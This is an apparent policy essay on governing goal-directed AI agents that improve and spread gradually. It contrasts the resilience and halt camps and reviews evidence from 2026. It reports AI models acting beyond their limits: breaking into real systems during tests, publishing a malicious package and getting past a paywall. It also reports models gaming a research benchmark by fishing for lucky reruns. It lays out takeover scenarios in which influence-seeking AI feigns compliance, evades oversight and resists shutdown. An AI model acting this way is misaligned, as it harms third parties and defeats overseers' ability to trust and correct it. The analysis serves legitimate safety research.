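# Policy for goal-directed AI that arrives through slow takeoff and gradual diffusion

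## Why do the usual AI policies not fit agents that spread slowly?

Two sets of recommendations have dominated the debate over advanced AI policy since 2025. One comes from people who regard AI as a powerful but ordinary tool, comparable to electricity, and expect its effects on society to take decades. They recommend resilience, which means building society's capacity to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt. The other comes from people who expect AI systems to pursue their own goals and to become far more capable than any human within a few years. They recommend that governments halt or greatly slow the development of such systems.

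Each of the two usual policy packages combines a view of what AI is with a view of how fast it arrives, but one view can be true without the other. AI systems might pursue goals, including unintended ones, and still improve over years and enter firms and public offices one task at a time. Neither camp wrote its advice for that situation, and it is not obvious that either camp's advice would work in it.

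### Goals, takeoff and diffusion

Goal-directed AI picks and adjusts its actions to bring about an outcome, including when obstacles arise, whether or not it has a mind. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that argues for a halt, gives the chess program Stockfish as an example. If an opponent blocks one plan, Stockfish switches to another, and it keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does. The definition can also fit an AI agent, which plans and takes many steps on someone's behalf using tools, accounts or money.

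An AI system that becomes more capable does not necessarily become more goal-directed. A very capable system might drop a task at the first error message, while a mediocre one tries every way around it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) criticises much earlier work on AI safety for treating goal-directedness as a tendency to achieve goals, since a system may fail for lack of skill as well as for lack of persistence. Psychologists face the same difficulty with people. One of their tests gives subjects sets of letters, some of which cannot form a word, and measures how long they keep trying.

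Goals matter to policy because a system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. MIRI argues that a system can better achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, keeps that goal and controls more resources. Attempts to switch it off or retrain it then become obstacles. The result would be influence-seeking, which is behaviour aimed at gaining or keeping power and resources, whatever the final goal. MIRI allows that this may be no more than a nuisance while the system is less intelligent than people, but the argument doesn't depend on how quickly the system became capable.

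That speed is the subject of a separate debate, about takeoff, which is the rise of AI capability from roughly human level to far above it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey for the research organisation RAND, set out two ways to measure it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the clock: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, a slow one decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used the economy. His takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff is extremely rapid by historical standards. For policy the useful sense of "slow" is a rise over years and in visible steps, which is close to what Christiano meant and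 which Bostrom would mostly have called moderate. (The date at which a takeoff begins is another matter again. It could begin late and still be over in a month.)

Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability into firms, governments and daily life. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when widely used products contain it, and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security. The gaps can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. The gaps can also look very short, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. People dispute whether the ChatGPT figure measures diffusion, because opening an account takes a minute, while reorganising a hospital or a law firm around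 a new tool takes much longer.

Takeoff and diffusion can run at different speeds. If takeoff is fast and diffusion slow, capabilities jump inside laboratories while outsiders see little change, which worries some forecasters because few people would be watching. If takeoff is gradual and diffusion fast, the economy can change a great deal without a jump in capabilities. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers who expect a gradual takeoff usually expect the two to move together, while those who expect a rapid one think their speeds could differ. Neither speed determines whether the systems have goals. The RAND survey defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by performance at economically valuable work, and notes that a system could meet that standard without the autonomous pursuit of goals that raises safety concerns.

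Whether AI systems pursue goals, how fast they improve and how fast they spread are logically separate questions, although the answers may well influence one another. MIRI holds that solving problems over a long horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour. If so, customers who pay for agents that can finish long projects are also paying for goal-directedness. Sarma and colleagues note that sufficiently capable systems might also speed up their own deployment. These links make some combinations more likely than others, but they do not rule out goal-directed agents that improve and spread over years. MIRI's link makes that combination easier to imagine, since demand for long projects would bring goal-directed agents into the economy at whatever pace their ability grew.

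### Resilience or a halt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but deny that greater capability quickly produces social effects. Before a new method changes the economy, somebody has to build products, people have to decide to use them, and organisations have to alter their routines, sometimes along with norms and laws. Each stage limits how fast AI can spread. Electric motors did little for factories until owners redesigned the whole building around the production line, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course over decades.

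Narayanan and Kapoor's other premise is that AI is a tool people can control by fairly familiar means: audits, monitoring, circuit breakers, and access rules that give a system only what its task requires. They also argue that organisations will not trust a system with consequential decisions until it has performed reliably where less is at stake. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it ran anything important. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could clarify it.

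If AI causes harm gradually, and mostly through people who use it carelessly or for bad ends, then resilience is a fairly natural policy, because society can strengthen its defences where the harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous AI capabilities from most people by restricting models, chips or knowledge. They think it can't be enforced and would concentrate power in a few companies whose failures would then affect everyone.

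Advocates of a halt start from the opposite view of control. MIRI argues that AI more capable than humans will very probably be goal-oriented, that current training methods will very probably give it the wrong goals, and that it will not stay at the human level for long. Much of the argument depends on this last claim. According to MIRI, the most important problems do not appear in weaker systems, so developers will first encounter them in a system already too powerful for any mistake to be acceptable. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

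*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025), gave the best-known picture of such speed. In its scenario, AI systems take over AI research itself, and within a single year they go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. Diffusion is nearly as quick, with machines running most of the economy by about 2029, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. The scenario was a forecast and expressly not a recommendation. The AI Futures Project published its recommendation, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In that plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

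"Halt" thus covers a range of proposals. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict large-scale training and dangerous research while leaving current applications in use. The AI Futures Project wants AI development to reach the same outcome more slowly. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers". The proposals share the belief that goal-directed AI will advance beyond human control if development continues at its present pace.

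### The case that neither package covers

The table below sorts scenarios by whether AI is goal-directed and how fast it arrives. For simplicity, it combines takeoff and diffusion, so "fast" means a rapid rise in ability followed by rapid spread.

| | Fast arrival | Slow arrival |
|---|---|---|
| **AI pursues goals of its own** | The halt package (MIRI, AI Futures Project): control fails before anyone can learn from mistakes | No established package: agents with possibly wrong goals gain ability and responsibilities over years |
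| **AI is a tool without goals of its own** | No package designed for it: sudden shocks from misuse and job loss, with people still in command of the tools | The resilience package (Narayanan and Kapoor): institutions adapt as effects appear |

The columns separate the positions more sharply than the papers do. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, as long as diffusion stays slow, which would extend their claim partway into the left-hand column. *AI 2027* places the climb in a single year but treats a pace about five times slower as plausible. At that pace the climb would take about five years, and the scenario would begin to look like a slow takeoff.

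Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a middle position between the two is useful. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later article, they warn that mixing parts of both risks producing an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". However, the same article gives the best reason to think that the mixture in the top right of the table is consistent. They explain that their economic argument (better capabilities will not remove the barriers to diffusion) and their safety argument (control is feasible without alignment) hardly overlap, and that a reader can coherently accept one and reject or doubt the other. They assume here that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible. But someone who accepts slow diffusion and doubts easy control need not invoke superintelligence, at least for the early years, because large numbers of agents with roughly human ability and real responsibilities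 are enough to raise the problem.

If goal-directed agents spread slowly, the economic half of the resilience package still holds, but its premise about control fails, particularly the idea that gradual adoption weeds out bad systems. Low-stakes trials catch the paperclip robot because its fault shows on the first errand. They are much less useful against a system that behaves well on small errands because good behaviour leads to larger ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a system with misaligned objectives may appear compliant and helpful because aligned behaviour is useful to it, so passing behavioural tests becomes weaker evidence of alignment as capability rises. The paper also describes the evidence for deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal, so this is a possibility to plan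 for, not an established fact about deployed systems. Under slow diffusion, every passed test earns an agent wider permissions, perhaps a bigger budget or a longer stretch without review. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this process to keep unreliable systems in low-stakes roles, but it would promote a strategically compliant system to the highest-stakes ones.

Market discipline can also miss influence-seeking agents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to avoid poorly controlled AI because it will make too many errors to be worth using. But an influence-seeking agent might make no errors that its owner notices, and might be very profitable for years.

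They have a serious reply, which is that deception is an engineering problem. They argue that better AI also improves the detection of deception, that people can examine a system from the inside, and that there are further defences downstream of the system. Slow arrival helps their case, since it gives engineers time to find out what works. But safety then depends on detection keeping pace with concealment, rather than on the ordinary pattern of technology adoption, and nobody can tell from the history of electricity whether it will.

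The halt package fails because its premise about speed does not hold in this case, although its premise about goals holds by assumption. If agents near human ability work in ordinary firms for years, some will fail in ways that people notice and survive, and developers will have more than one try. A commenter on *The Problem* at the forum LessWrong wrote that a three-year window with near-human systems would make an AI takeover much harder to analyse, and guessed that takeover would be a third as likely. This is only one person's estimate, but the argument for a halt does depend on whether there is such a window.

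MIRI could answer that a slow takeoff may give false reassurance. Developers may train away the misconduct they can see while the disposition behind it survives undetected, and observers who see early systems deceive clumsily may conclude that deception is harmless. This is a serious objection, and extra time alone doesn't guarantee safety. But the case for a halt drew its urgency from the claim that there would be no second chance, and in a slow takeoff no particular day is clearly the last safe one. Each year's agents resemble the previous year's and are somewhat more useful, so stopping means giving up more each year, while the reason to stop looks much the same. An agreement that restricts new training but not current applications would also leave out agents already at work, which could keep spreading to new firms and offices.

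Either recommendation could still be right for agents that spread slowly, but it would need a new defence because its advocates' original argument doesn't apply to this case.

This scenario would also become more important if advocates of a slowdown succeeded. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) summarises *AI 2040*, in which a verified deal between the United States and China bans runaway "intelligence explosions", where AI rapidly improves AI, and about a decade of cautious development follows. AI does most of the work during that decade, and only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s. A successful slowdown would therefore still require governing agents that become more capable over years.

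### What the two camps agree on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint essay by the two rival teams. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland represented *AI 2027*, and Narayanan and Kapoor represented the normal-technology view. Nicholas Carlini brought the teams together and wrote the first draft. The essay grew out of a workshop that July, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. The teams' forecasts for the next few years overlap considerably, but the policies they all support are more relevant here.

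They agree that alignment is unsolved and that, on the current trajectory, AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. They support investing in alignment research but don't think it should be the last line of defence. They think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none of them enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They disagree about what happens later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other methods of control to help manage the effects of AI. *AI 2027* expects those methods to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, so it considers alignment indispensable for strong AGI, the essay's term for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, at least as well, faster and more cheaply.

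The joint position is that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decision-making. A footnote from the *AI 2027* side adds that it may make sense to hand over important responsibilities one day, after rigorous demonstrations of alignment or control, but that nobody is close to providing these.

Both teams would require developers of the most advanced systems to be open about their safety measures. They want independent auditors to evaluate systems during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside researchers, and governments with enough technical expertise to follow events. Both teams regard rapid capability gains in secret as dangerous and potentially catastrophic, although they disagree about whether automated AI research would produce such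 gains. They say the public should quickly receive information about capabilities, safety incidents and the constraints that companies place on their models.

Most of these substantial agreements suit a slow spread of goal-directed agents rather well, but two of them leave a gap when combined. The Asterisk essay holds that current AI must not control critical systems, and also that AI's diffusion through the economy is generally good. If AI spread quickly, the line between the two might be easy enough to see. When it spreads slowly, diffusion consists of thousands of small transfers of responsibility, each sensible by itself, and an institution could hand over control of something critical without ever deciding to. The essay does not explain how to recognise when a long series of permitted steps has added up to such control.

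Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor the *AI 2027* team plans for strong AGI that arrives slowly, though both mention it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, which laboratories could not produce by scaling up language models and which would require long feedback from the real world. They concede that their view of AI as a normal technology would have failed if strong AGI came within a decade. If it came more gradually, their framework might remain helpful, but they think that outcome is too far off for anyone to reasonably foresee and plan for. The *AI 2027* team discusses slow arrival in a footnote. If AI takes a long time to go from matching the best humans in many jobs to matching them in nearly all jobs, the team expects it to stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI exists.

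Taken together, these remarks describe a stretch of years in which the old framework is wearing out and the emergency has not been declared. Perhaps nobody can plan for the end of that road. The years along the way are another matter, because decisions about which agents to trust, and with what, will be made in them regardless. A policy for those years has to answer questions that neither package was designed for:

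1. How can an employer or a regulator tell whether an agent with a good record has the intended goal, or merely behaves well while its permissions are growing?
2. By what route could agents of roughly human ability do catastrophic harm, if none of them can take control alone?
3. Could people lose their say over the economy and the state even if every agent did exactly what its owner asked?
4. If governments pause something, should they stop training, release or use, and what should they do with the time?
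5. Which harms can a resilient society absorb and repair, and which would destroy its means of repair?
6. Which powers should agents not hold, who can enforce the limit, and what evidence would justify lifting it?
7. What observation, agreed in advance, should bring stricter rules into force when every year looks much like the one before?

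## Is AI goal-directed and slow to spread today?

By late 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence, of uneven quality, on whether AI pursues goals, how fast it is improving and how quickly it is spreading. AI agents clearly pursue the tasks people give them, sometimes going well beyond the limits those people intended. Their abilities are growing faster than they were a year earlier. How quickly they are spreading depends a lot on whose adoption one counts.

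### Goals

The most detailed evidence on goals comes from accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret from a target machine. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment gave it access. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours, without the cyber safeguards in the released products.

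Claude Mythos 5 went to the greatest lengths. It read that a simulated user would periodically install a Python package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and it decided to publish malicious code there under that name. Registration required an email address, and email providers asked for a phone number. Over more than a thousand actions, the model tried many providers, looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and finally found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It published the package, and fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

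This closely fits the definition of goal-directed AI. The model kept replacing steps that failed, much as Stockfish does when an opponent blocks a plan, but it was acting outside a board game. It is less clear what the model thought it was doing, since it described the internet as a simulation throughout the run. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems, whereas the original had said so for about 1 percent of its actions.

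To test whether better evidence would have changed the model's conduct, Anthropic edited what the model had just seen at chosen points in the transcript and restarted it from there. Adding signs of a real internet shortly before the model committed to the PyPI plan raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed near 45 percent. Stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, although in 22 percent of runs the model then looked for a simulated way to do it.

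Another of these experiments comes close to measuring persistence separately from skill. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when three turns of its own activity had followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action largely because it has already started. That is worrying in an agent that works for days, but it isn't resistance to shutdown, because losing sight of an instruction is different from resisting it and nobody tried to switch the model off.

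The other models behaved somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, because the fictional target had the same name. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records. It was much less likely to proceed when given added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most of the restarted runs.

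Anthropic calls the conduct misaligned and attributes it to recklessness and reasoning biased towards finishing the task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence. Mythos 5 gathered credentials and looked for money because the exercise seemed to require them. This influence-seeking was small and temporary, and nothing in the transcript indicates that the model sought the resources for later use.

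Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for such behaviour and found no further case of similar severity. But most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no opportunity for it, so the search is weak evidence of how models would behave if they had one. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30 percent, always after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The decline is encouraging, but Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

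The misconfiguration is not a complete explanation either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model again took a series of unauthorised actions.

Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it has engaged METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, to investigate the incidents again. METR had already examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concludes that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without people knowing. This goes further than Anthropic's finding, since such a deployment would hardly be part of anyone's assigned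 task. But METR claims only that the agents could plausibly have started a minimal deployment, not that they did.

### The speed of capability

METR also supplied the main evidence on speed. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

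The estimate relies on a benchmark index. Anthropic's models' scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of doing the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

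METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80 percent of it. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to more acceleration over the next year.

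METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. That is a reasonable commercial motive, and perhaps a reasonable safety one, but it leaves the public unable to check an important measurement of AI progress in 2026.

A test by the research group Epoch AI seems at first to contradict METR. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with those of a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and had to do the whole project alone, from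 the first idea to the analysis of results. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent once Epoch corrected for how much the model's technique slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would look like progress. Their transcripts show that they recognised the effect on their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This is also evidence about goals, because the models pursued the score when Epoch wanted a discovery. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had the human method in their training data but still did not fully match it. Owen and Bye infer that AI still has difficulty carrying out ideas as well as having them.

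The results are compatible because METR measured how quickly people and AI together improve models at tasks with clear answers, while Epoch tested whether AI could complete an open-ended project alone. An assistant that writes code and runs experiments can speed up a laboratory long before it can replace the researchers. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life".

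Smaller studies support this picture of AI as a strong assistant. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants one of two models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up from the newer model alone, though on a single task. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that the code is as good as it used to be. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Even by his estimate, research output rose by a much smaller multiple than the amount of code.

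### Diffusion among people and among organisations

A person can start using a personal agent in an evening without anyone's permission. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. OpenAI offers a rival called Dots. Account numbers show that consumers who want an agent face few obstacles, though they don't measure how much people let these agents do.

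An organisation has to decide whether an agent's work is good enough to rely on, and Epoch AI has tested this on its own tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models some of the staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the same standards as people's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and found that none met the standard for an employee. Epoch's work happens largely on computers, so models probably fall further short of the standards of many other employers.

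Spending has nevertheless grown quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Customers evidently find the products worth paying for. But a small number of heavy users, such as software companies, could account for much of the growth, and one cannot tell from revenue whether a firm has reorganised its work or only given its staff a better search tool.

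AI use can also be widespread but infrequent. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. These figures are over two years old and surely too low for 2026, but both sides in the dispute over diffusion have argued about what they mean.

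Narayanan and Kapoor cite them as a sign that AI is spreading at an ordinary pace. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. Its main argument is that the boldest adopters set the pace of diffusion, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious. Hospitals took years to adopt software that predicts sepsis because each one had to buy it, install it and train its doctors, none of which a general-purpose chatbot requires. By the time of the reply, in 2025, one study had found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another that use among legal professionals had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year, with much of this use bypassing institutions.

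The AI Futures Project adds that its forecast depends on adoption only by AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories matter most because they face little regulation, know how to use the technology and can apply it to making better AI. Slow adoption by insurers or schools would not delay that work.

In Asterisk's joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor still think adoption sets the pace of diffusion, however capable AI is. They also think benchmarks measure the wrong thing, so a model may outscore every programmer on a coding test and still be unable to do a programmer's job. Many kinds of rare errors keep it out of work where mistakes have serious consequences. For now, Epoch's tests of real work support them on this point.

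The disagreement is partly about what counts as diffusion. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look over a treatment plan has adopted AI, but the doctor still decides. This kind of advisory use has spread as fast as the AI Futures Project predicted. The transfer of responsibility to AI matters most if agents may have the wrong goals, and it seems to be slower, so Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument on this point. Their reply is weakest on the AI laboratories. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code suggests that at least one laboratory adopts AI about as fast as the technology allows, and a laboratory's adoption matters far more than its share of employment would indicate.

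### The joint essay's forecasts

Some of the forecasts that the two teams made together in November 2025 have already met events.

| Forecast by both teams | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course: METR finds Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly saturated |
| Before strong AGI, AI will mostly be a tool and unable to work alone for long periods | Wrong about working alone: Claude models did so for 10 to 34 hours in the incidents |
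| Automating parts of AI research will speed it up, but not dramatically | Doubtful: METR estimates a doubling at Anthropic, mostly due to AI |
| By early 2029, AI will not be able to discover new science independently | Wrong: AI proved major open conjectures in 2026 |
| AI may still fail at everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Open, though no model yet meets Epoch's standard for an employee |
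| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Open |

AI's proofs in mathematics showed the forecast about science to be wrong more than two years early. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that mathematics suits AI unusually well, because anyone can check a finished proof without running an experiment or waiting for customer feedback. That is true, and it may explain why the same year's models did so badly at inventing a training method. But the forecast made no exception for mathematics. The *AI 2027* team had also signed it, though they only barely agreed with it. Since both camps expected AI to take longer, the forecast's failure doesn't favour either one.

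### How well late 2026 fits the case

Today's AI only partly fits the scenario's assumption about goals. Current agents are goal-directed and are misaligned often enough to matter, but they are usually carrying somebody's task too far. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. But a milder version has occurred in ordinary work. Bot Mutiny reports that during an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude requested an access token and got round a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. Such an agent can do real damage, but it is easier to govern than one with lasting aims of its own, because its pursuit tends to end with the task and a clear, recent instruction usually stops it.

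Gradual diffusion accurately describes most of the economy, where people consult AI freely but are more reluctant to hand over responsibility to it. It is a poor description of what is happening inside the AI companies.

Takeoff has been faster than the case assumes. A slow takeoff should last years and proceed in visible steps. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic's models made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in the year to October 2026. The steps are also becoming harder to see, partly because of the redactions and partly because measurement is becoming less reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that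 its models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

If progress stayed at twice its old pace, advances that would have taken six years would take three, and the slow-takeoff case would still apply. If AI's contribution to research keeps growing, those advances could take much less time, and 2026 would have been an early year of a fast takeoff.

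## How could AI agents cause a catastrophe without a sudden leap in ability?

In a slow takeoff, no AI agent goes from harmless to unstoppable overnight, and an agent of roughly human ability could not defeat a government by itself. A catastrophe would require many agents to go wrong together, people to give agents so much control that they could not take it back, or one company to get so far ahead that nobody could restrain it.

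The best-known account of such a catastrophe is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Its two-part story assumes that AI is already in wide use and that nobody has found a reliable way to make it try to do what people want. Christiano, who also proposed the economic definition of slow takeoff, thinks that even several years of gradual change would be dangerous, and that faster progress would be worse.

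### Goals that are easy to measure

The first part contrasts two tasks. Somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which ones work and send more of those. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is much harder to do by trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to improve the pursuit of measurable goals faster than the pursuit of other goals. For example, reported crime would fall faster than actual crime, and wealth on paper would grow faster than its owners' real control over resources.

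At first, AI appears to succeed at raising companies' profits and reducing complaints about the police. A police force with ordinary abilities may have to reduce complaints mainly by policing better, but a far more powerful search for ways to lower the number will also find easier methods, such as hiding failures, discouraging people from complaining and creating a false sense of security. Christiano expects the pursuit of profit to drift similarly towards manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

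People will notice some of this, and for a while they will choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. These fixes become harder as the systems grow more complex, until people need AI to make them, and that AI also pursues measurable goals. Eventually, millions of systems resist large reforms that would lower their scores. There may never be a day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really do get richer for a while, the changes resemble ordinary lobbying, and any country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

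In the comments beneath the essay, Tobias Baumann objected that organisations already chase what they can measure, and that AI might make this problem better or worse. Christiano replied that machine learning mostly consists of trying things and doing more of what works, though he agreed that advanced AI need not always work that way. Carl Shulman, who studies AI risk, doubted that people would stay only partly in control for long. He argued that if AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would use them to build better-aligned ones and to undo the manipulation, but if people had already lost the power to undo it, they would lose nearly all control. If he is right, the early years of a slow takeoff are especially important, because AI that still roughly serves its users can help them repair the measures.

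Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had read the first part as a story about narrow systems without much agency. Christiano rejected that reading in a reply to Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*. He had intended no such distinction, and thought it mattered little whether the systems pursued the measured objectives themselves or unrelated values that they had picked up in training. The systems in the first part are therefore agents too. They keep earning good scores while the scores lose their meaning, whereas in the second part some of them stop cooperating. (People might also lose influence if every AI did exactly as its owner asked, but that is a separate problem.)

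### Systems that behave well for the wrong reason

The second part of Christiano's story begins in training, which tries a huge number of ways for a system to behave and keeps those that score well. Once some of these involve a good understanding of the world, a system that seeks influence for its own purposes will also score well, because performing well gets it more influence.

Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. They could be common, because many goals give a system some reason to seek influence and few match what its developers intend. But developers train a system through small changes to something that already works, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely,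 that it would appear almost always despite a serious effort to prevent it. These are judgements, and nobody has measured the rate. The Claude incidents of 2026 don't settle the question, because Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task.

After release, AI systems that seek influence would make themselves useful by earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Occasionally, one would reveal its aim. An automated company might run off with the money, or a law-enforcement system might seize resources to avoid being switched off.

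At some point society becomes so dependent on automation that it could not recover from a correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a model, a flaw or an incentive. Until then, AI systems have a reason to behave well, because one that betrayed its owners could expect people to catch and replace it. Afterwards that reason is gone, even if nothing visible has changed, and a system might gain more from a collapse than from continued service.

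Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during some other emergency, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few AI systems fail and make the emergency worse, which puts more systems into situations unlike any in their training. Frightened people also make mistakes. When the emergency is over, capable influence-seeking systems remain and people can't get rid of them. It could also happen quietly, if military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

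In the same comments, Ngo reasonably objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose in a collapse, so they should police one another. He compared them to world leaders, who could in theory all launch coups at once but have no way to commit to such a plan. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered with China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power around the same time without any strong pact between them. An influence-seeker might likewise act without a strong pact if it expected that people would otherwise take back the power they had lost.

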